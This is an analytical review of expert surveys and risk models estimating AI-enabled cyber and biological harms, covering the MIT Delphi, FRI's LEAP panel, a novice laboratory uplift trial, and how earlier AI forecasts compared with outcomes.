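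According to the panel's estimates, expected damage rose with every step up in AI capability. The distribution was also very lopsided, and at least three-quarters of the simulated runs gave less damage than the mean. The upper tail grew longer as the assumed AI became more capable, which is reasonable because the experts had seen what the AI of 2025 could do but had to imagine more capable systems.

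The experts agreed much less about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the spread also widened as the test tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so two experts who start from a baseline of 60% have little room to differ, whereas one may expect twice as many attackers and the other fifty times as many. Since the model multiplies the factors, a disagreement about the number of attackers changes the damage estimate by the same ratio.

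Some individual answers were hard to explain. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's, as people who treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation does not mean an expert is wrong, since the whole group might be.

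In seven of the nine risk models, AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for these results, not the human panel. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the risk models for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. But those comparisons still depend on the estimates. If two attacks differ twofold in estimated damage and either estimate could be off by a factor of ten, a defender can learn very little from their order.

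### Computer worms, estimated both ways

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy or lock up data. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

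Both worms depended on powerful methods of breaking into common software. The US National Security Agency had developed these methods, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Halstead and Righetti call such methods "elite exploits" and argue that developing them is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm. Attackers used the leaked exploits in both worms within two months, which suggests that few other obstacles remained once the exploits were available.

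The study's survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026, had 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each wave. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

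Halstead and Righetti then estimated the risk with a model built from attackers' skill, their willingness and the likely damage, and also asked respondents directly for the total. In the model, the AI capability added roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. In the direct answers, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 about tripled, and expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

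The dollar figures measure different things, since the model stops at the first major worm and the direct question covers every worm in the year. Both methods still point to a large increase, which is some evidence that the model has not left out a factor the respondents thought decisive. Agreement between two separate groups would be stronger evidence, because these respondents had already read an earlier version of the report.

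Part of the survey is already out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved far better than earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. They do not think the condition has been met, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. The conditional estimates can still be useful after such a surprise, but the baseline goes out of date sooner because it describes a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025.

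### Asking for the parts or the whole

The clearest benefit of a risk model is that it shows where people disagree. In the worms survey, experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on the size of the risk, but they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level hackers are. Asking only for the total risk would have hidden these disagreements. A trial could help settle the question about hackers, but not the one about states.

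A model can only break down harms that its author has thought of. Righetti's model leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, and Righetti suggests treating the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. SaferAI's method has particular trouble with attacks that do not happen yet, such as Murray and colleagues' example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero, so the experts would have to invent an absolute number instead of adjusting a known one. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack need a different approach. The method is therefore weakest on novel harms, where analysts need it most, and strongest on existing harms that AI amplifies.

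Errors in the factors also combine. Suppose a model has six factors, and the experts know each to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will be right to within a factor of about

3^√6 ≈ 15

If a risk model multiplies six estimates and each is wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. A simulation that draws every factor independently assumes the errors are unrelated and so tend to partly cancel. But experts are often optimistic or pessimistic about every factor, so SaferAI's simulation takes all the factors in any one run from the same expert. This keeps each expert's answers together, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

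A harder problem is that attackers and defenders change their behaviour as AI improves. The nine cyber models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster. They also assume that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs each attack once a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. Expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate, a model that holds everything else constant gives $20 million. But easy profits might attract another 100 gangs, raising the damage to $40 million. Alarmed companies might then improve their defences until only 12% of attacks succeed, reducing it to $24 million. The model's estimate could be too low or too high, depending on who reacts first and how strongly. The National Academies raised much the same objection to fixed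 probabilities in the government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had given SaferAI feedback on the pilot paper, questioned whether the multiplication was worth doing. He suspects that experts would be more accurate if organisers described an AI model in detail and asked how much damage it would cause in a year. They could then account for surges in profitable attacks, better defences and government intervention, most of which the multiplication leaves out. He objects to deriving the total mechanically from narrow questions, but thinks it useful for experts to explain their totals, with rough models if they like, so that others can check the reasoning.

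SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to answer, and they cited older studies in which breaking up a question produced better judgments. They said experts asked for a total may imagine different scenarios without saying so, so nobody can tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. A single total also doesn't show which part of an attack to defend against. They conceded that combining the parts might lose whatever accuracy the narrower questions gain, and that they had not tested this. They hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the estimates of the total to find where the model is unrealistic.

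They had also argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger answered that this is a poor reason to prefer such questions, and he seems clearly right. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they disagree about the model, and publishing only the product of the factors the organiser chose hides that disagreement. It is still unclear which method is more accurate. There is no outcome from an AI-enabled epidemic to test the two methods against, and Murray and colleagues have not yet checked their cyber models against real incidents, although they could do so for ransomware.

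GovAI's studies show that organisers can use both a calculator and experts' direct estimates of the total. Righetti's reviewers could override the calculator, and several did, although the reviewers' final answers mostly stayed near its result. It would be better still to ask experts for the total before showing them the factors, and again afterwards. If an expert first said 1% and the calculator then gave 0.2%, the facilitator could ask what accounts for the difference. It might reflect a mistake or a route to disaster missing from the model.

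## Broad expert panels that rate many AI risks

A detailed model of one kind of attack does little to help someone choose among many harms. Two large expert panels published results in 2026 that cover a much wider range. In an MIT-led Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AI disasters, global catastrophes and cybercrime. Simple arithmetic on the Delphi results suggests an 85% chance of at least one AI catastrophe within five years. Similar arithmetic on the institute's results gives about a 16% chance of a much smaller disaster over nearly the same period.

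### The 272-expert Delphi

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited experts through email, nominations from other participants, professional networks and a public form where experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited by email or nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

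The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and before the second and third rounds they saw the group's earlier ratings and anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, about eight on average. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

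For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

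Under business as usual, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Experts who knew about it | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
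| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks came second for the probability of catastrophe and tied for first on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. With mitigations, the estimated probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the first three in the table. It stayed at 5% or more for all 24. The estimates that fell most had started high, but Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether experts think those risks are easier to reduce or the estimates only had further to fall.

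### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten categories of harm. Its top level included more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or more, and civilisation-scale intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to rate each risk at the highest level that any of its possible harms reached. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

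It could also do so without any single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the survey asked how likely each level of harm was over five years, and some experts added up losses. One wrote that "AI financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole were thriving.

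The claim about scams is hard to check. Losses in FBI complaints that mentioned AI came to $893 million, far below $20 billion. But if Americans really lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, AI's share would only need to be about one dollar in seven to reach $20 billion. An expert who adds up such losses could reasonably put the chance of catastrophe from fraud near 100%, while one who considers only a single enormous theft could reasonably say 2%.

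The scale also had a gap between the "severe" level, which stopped at $10 billion, and the "catastrophic" level, which began at $100 billion, because Saeri and colleagues had raised the upper threshold after a pilot test. Someone who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round down or up, and one participant asked which level to choose. Since the other levels had no such gap, some people may well have rounded up.

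### Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers a new set of questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

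In Wave 9 (19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

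The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. For this question and the one on cybercrime, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
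|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

An overall forecast would also need the probability of each scenario. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, experts on average gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress lies somewhere between the other two, the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 is between about 0.3% and 0.7%. This range is rough because it combines averages with medians from a different year. The 2025 question also asked what other panellists would say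 in 2030, which isn't quite the same as asking what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error involving this framing, according to a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

The median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progress is rapid and AI overtakes the best humans. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The forecasts imply growth of 14% a year from 2025 to 2031 if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid. Perhaps experts expect defences to improve, or they based their forecasts too closely on the latest total of $21 billion. These forecasts will be easy to score, unlike the catastrophe forecasts.

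### Where the 16% and the 85% come from

The institute asked about the AI-driven event in two steps. Forecasters gave the probability that it would happen by 2050 and then, assuming that it would, said when. The institute had used the same form for a question about artificial general intelligence in the previous wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In Wave 9, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. For experts, the probability by 2031 is therefore

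0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%

and for superforecasters it is 17.5%.

For the Delphi, suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that they are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

This is on the low side if the risks are independent. Using the actual figures for the five risks in the first table and 10% for each of the other 13 gives 91%.

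Neither result is a forecast that anyone made. The 16% is the product of two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it would happen by 2031, if it happened at all, at 25%, 10% and 50% respectively. The medians are 62% and 25%, which also multiply to about 16%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2031 are 7.5%, 6.2% and 45%, with a median of 7.5%. Some forecasters may also have overlooked the condition and named the year by which they thought the event had a 25% chance of happening.

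The 85% depends on the false assumption that the catastrophes are independent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe and that catastrophes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. They note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so two ratings may refer to the same attack. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company's rush to release a model made such an attack possible, the attack could therefore count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics.

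A common cause can greatly lower the chance of at least one catastrophe, even if the categories do not overlap. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI develops in a dangerous way. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 1.25% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 36%.

The experts rated each risk separately, so they didn't have to consider what their answers implied together. If the risks were independent, an expert who gave each of eight risks a 10% chance was implying a 57% chance of at least one catastrophe. The expert might have rejected that number if they had seen it. The survey could have shown participants this combined probability, or asked them directly for the chance of a catastrophe from any AI risk.

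### Why a single risk still scores higher than all of them

Dependence between the risks cannot explain the whole difference between the panels. Even if all 24 risks led to exactly the same catastrophes, the chance of at least one would equal the highest single figure, 21.5%, which is still above Wave 9's 16%. Wave 9's figure should be at least as high, because almost any event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also count there, where 50 deaths were enough. The two panels must therefore have held different beliefs or answered different questions.

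Part of the difference arises because the business-as-usual scenario rules out new safeguards, while the institute's question about the event did not. With mitigations, the highest figure in the Delphi is 12%, which is below 16%. But this removes the conflict only if the risks overlap almost completely. Weapons and environmental harm are both at 12%, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe from the two would be 23%.

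The broad definition of catastrophe explains more. Without the intangible harms, it is hard to see how power centralisation could reach 18%. Those harms matter less for weapons and cyberattacks, which can more easily kill people or destroy property, but accumulated losses may raise the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level requires. Wave 9's question was about an event, so it would not count the slow decline of democracy or thousands of separate thefts.

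Epidemics probably account for only a small part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The 2025 biosecurity survey's median estimates of the yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, or 1.5% and 7.3% over five years. The survey's death threshold was also only a tenth of the one used for the 21% estimate.

The averaging method probably widens the gap, since Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the institute mostly reports medians. On AI welfare, one participant was more than 99.999% sure that the risk would come to nothing, yet the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 5% even with mitigations. (Saeri and colleagues caution that the scale had no category for harm to AI systems, which confused many people who rated this risk.)

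The response scale may also have raised the figures. People who are unsure tend to spread their points across whatever options a form offers, which psychologists call partition dependence. An even split of 100 points across five levels puts 20 on each, close to the highest figures in the study. An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2% but moved halfway towards an even split would answer 11%, or 6% if the scale had ten levels.

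This explanation fits the narrow range of the results particularly well. With mitigations, every risk falls between 5% and 12%, though the risks include both toxic content and weapons of mass destruction. It would be surprising if the true chances of catastrophe from such different causes varied by a factor of less than three. Wave 9's experts could give forecasts as low as 0.08%, but they were considering an event with about 800 times as many deaths, so the comparison doesn't prove that the scale caused the narrow range.

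Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning half of a panel to use the five levels and asking the other half only for the probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues have also published their data, so anyone can check how many experts gave each level about 20 points and how far the medians are from the means.

Selection is the remaining explanation. Nearly all the Delphi's participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, some had volunteered, and each rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than other experts. LEAP chose experts for their prominence in AI, economics or policy, which selects less directly for concern about AI risk. If the 80% of invitees who did not complete the Delphi survey would have put weapons and cyberattacks at 2%, including them would lower the figure from 21% to about 6%.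 Selection could therefore matter a lot, but only if these people hold very different views, and nobody has surveyed them to find out.

In Wave 9, superforecasters, whom the institute did not choose for an interest in AI, gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts did. This is some reason to doubt that experts in general exaggerate. LEAP also questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. However, repeated questioning does not correct a panel that was unrepresentative from the start.

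We also can't assume that Wave 9 is right and the Delphi wrong. A related question listed beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) has a forecast of 40% for an AI malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. That is more than twice Wave 9's figure, for a more severe event that excludes deliberate attacks. Saeri and colleagues cite a Metaculus forecast on the same event as evidence that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. But every forecast from 2% to 100% is within an order of magnitude of 20%, so hardly any forecast could fail that test.

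### Rankings and absolute probabilities

If the response scale and the choice of participants raise every rating by a similar amount, the order of the risks may still be useful. But the highest-rated risks score too close together to rank exactly. Three tie at 3.49 for average severity, and the fifth scores 3.44. The intervals for weapons and for false information overlap despite a gap of eight percentage points. Different people also rated each risk, so the 34 who rated environmental harm may have used the scale differently from the 84 who rated weapons.

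Saeri and colleagues avoided both problems in one further question, which showed every expert all 24 risks and asked which three concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of experts chose them, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Dangerous capabilities also made the top five, so these three risks stand out however the researchers asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity, so its position depends heavily on the question.

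Even the firmest result concerns a category that is too broad for many purposes. It covers malware, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens, so its high rank doesn't show that experts are especially worried about epidemics. In Wave 9, forecasters mentioned cyberattacks more often than deliberate weaponisation, which suggests that concern about hacking may account for much of the Delphi's result. A government could reasonably use the ranking to decide that this group of threats needs closer study, but it would need answers to narrower questions to choose between computer security and the screening of DNA orders.

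The 10% figures in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* cannot support the paper's comparison with established risk management standards, under which a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" and would trigger mandatory safeguards. The standards that Saeri and colleagues cite come from American dam safety, where engineers estimate the chance that a particular dam will fail and how many people would die, whereas the Delphi's 10% might include a million deaths, lost wages or the end of privacy. Saeri and colleagues also say that their figures summarise belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. A regulator may have good reasons to require safeguards at a much lower probability, but it would first have to say which outcome it wants to prevent and ask experts about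 that.

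## AI risk forecasts checked against later results

Nobody can yet check the experts' probabilities of catastrophe against results, but some of the narrower forecasts behind them can now be checked. Most forecasters expected AI models' test scores to rise more slowly than they did. They also expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory more than it appeared to in the one large trial so far.

### The virology test

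In the 2025 epidemic survey, the median respondent thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped build the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

Respondents had to guess the human score as well as the AI's, because the institute compared models with the virologists only after seeing the survey results. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* also gives a baseline for individual virologists, who averaged 22.1% when each answered only questions from their own declared specialisms. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use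 any resource except colleagues and language models. The score is less poor than it looks, because virologists got credit only if they picked out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10, so someone guessing would be right at most one time in 16.

o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them. It scored 43.8% on the whole test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. A team is a fairer comparison than an individual because virologists at work can ask one another for help, and comparing a model with the best of five teams is a demanding test.

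A median date after 2030 still leaves some chance of an early result. If a forecaster's median was the start of 2031 and they expected a constant monthly chance until AI passed, they gave about a 3% chance to AI passing in the three months after the survey closed. One forecaster could be unlucky in this way, but most of the panel made the same mistake.

Part of the forecasters' mistake was probably misjudging what AI could already do. SecureBio dates the first model to outscore its virologists to February 2024, ten months before the survey opened. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached the survey's threshold for long-form questions on biological threats. Organisers could avoid some of these errors by testing current models first and showing forecasters the scores.

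### The laboratory trial

A model's good score on written questions does not show that a beginner could use its advice. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether beginners could, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked with minimal instructions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

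The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table gives the results for each task, as reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
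| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (p = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with success rates of 80% with models and 63% without.

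Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the same few people can account for a lead at several steps. A statistical model of how far each person got gave an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that language models helped. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models therefore probably helped modestly, and a large effect is unlikely.

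The result for all three core tasks is much less certain. Active Site points out that with only nine successes in total, one or two people could have changed which group did better. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

One possible reason the models did not help more is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgment that text cannot teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model, and people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Another possible reason is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio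 and the RAND Corporation. The models had often given incorrect advice, while models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date.

Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In their study of 57 novices, those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The difference in tasks probably explains the gap between the two studies, since both used models of roughly the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. One of Zhang and colleagues' eight sets of problems was the Virology Capabilities Test itself, where a novice could do well by passing on a model's answers. Models working alone often did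 better than the novices using them.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still cites the Active Site trial as evidence on laboratory work. It suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti, a senior author of the trial, calls for studies of expert teams. Such studies would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, and companies released four leading models while it was under way.

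### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before anyone knew the results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
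| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecast for the internet-only group was not clearly wrong. If the true success rate were 12%, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecast for the group with language models was much worse. If the true rate were 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, it would be 0.4%.

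The forecasters' error about AI's effect is harder to measure. Their median forecasts imply that AI models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3. The trial's 95% range for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes their forecast. The pooled analysis suggests an effect that large is unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and the virologists were furthest away, but the statistical support for this order is weak. Parry and colleagues ran four comparisons between groups, and none reached the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The nearest compared the virologists' forecast of 40% for the group with models with everyone else's forecast of 20% (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept their order in a little over 75% of the samples.

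The forecasters' ranking also depends on which quantity they are judged on. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks when they pooled their data (1.32). The two medians may come from different virologists, so the match could be a coincidence. But it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners, perhaps because routine laboratory work no longer seems difficult to them. A policymaker interested in how much AI adds might have learned more from the virologists than from the superforecasters.

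Some of the overestimate may have little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effect sizes in social science experiments.

### How the result changed estimates of epidemic risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

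This seems a small response to such a large surprise. The same forecasters said that if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 25% of people with models succeeded compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. By that standard, learning that 5% of people with models succeeded, when they had expected 27%, might have more than halved their estimates.

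A smaller change is reasonable for two reasons. A trial of 2025 models is weaker evidence about 2028 than a trial of 2026 models would be. Much of the original 0.3% also came from the risk of laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists, not from AI's help to novices. If that help accounted for only a third of the estimate, a fall to 0.2% would mean that forecasters no longer expected it to add any risk.

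The forecasters also agreed much more closely in the second survey. By then they had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts, and Dalkey's experiments showed that people move towards the group's answer even when it is wrong. The trial's result may therefore explain only part of the closer agreement.

The forecasters changed their forecasts for future trials more than their estimates of the outbreak risk. Their median forecast for people with language models is now a 7% success rate if the trial is repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures are close to the 2025 result, although the analysis of the conversations suggests that newer models give better advice. Having overestimated the success rate in 2025, the group could easily underestimate it next time. A repeat of the same size would not settle small differences between forecasters, because one extra success among 77 people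 raises the rate by 1.3 percentage points.

### Forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 existential risk tournament had answers, and four of those 38 were about AI's scores in tests and competitions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
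|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four of these events depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. They therefore favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that four unrelated events would give.

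Superforecasters gave lower forecasts than experts for both the test scores and the novices' results in the laboratory trial. This made them less accurate than experts on the test scores but more accurate on the trial. Their advantage in the trial may therefore reflect a general caution about dramatic change, which improves accuracy only when little changes.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For instance, the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

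Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change scores very well on such questions until one of the events occurs. The group medians did better than individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

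People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the website AI Digest, predicted AI scores for the end of 2025. The survey showed them the best scores at the time.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
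| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, and the forecast for fixing software was too high. The respondents expected fast progress and were forecasting only about a year ahead, so the survey cannot show how much the current scores helped them.

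The largest miss in percentage points was on Cybench, the test that SaferAI used to estimate cyber risk. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters had written and suggested two causes. Some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. In SaferAI's malware pilot, experts estimated the risk from a model that could solve the hardest Cybench puzzles. If AI reaches that level sooner than expected, those higher risk estimates also apply sooner.

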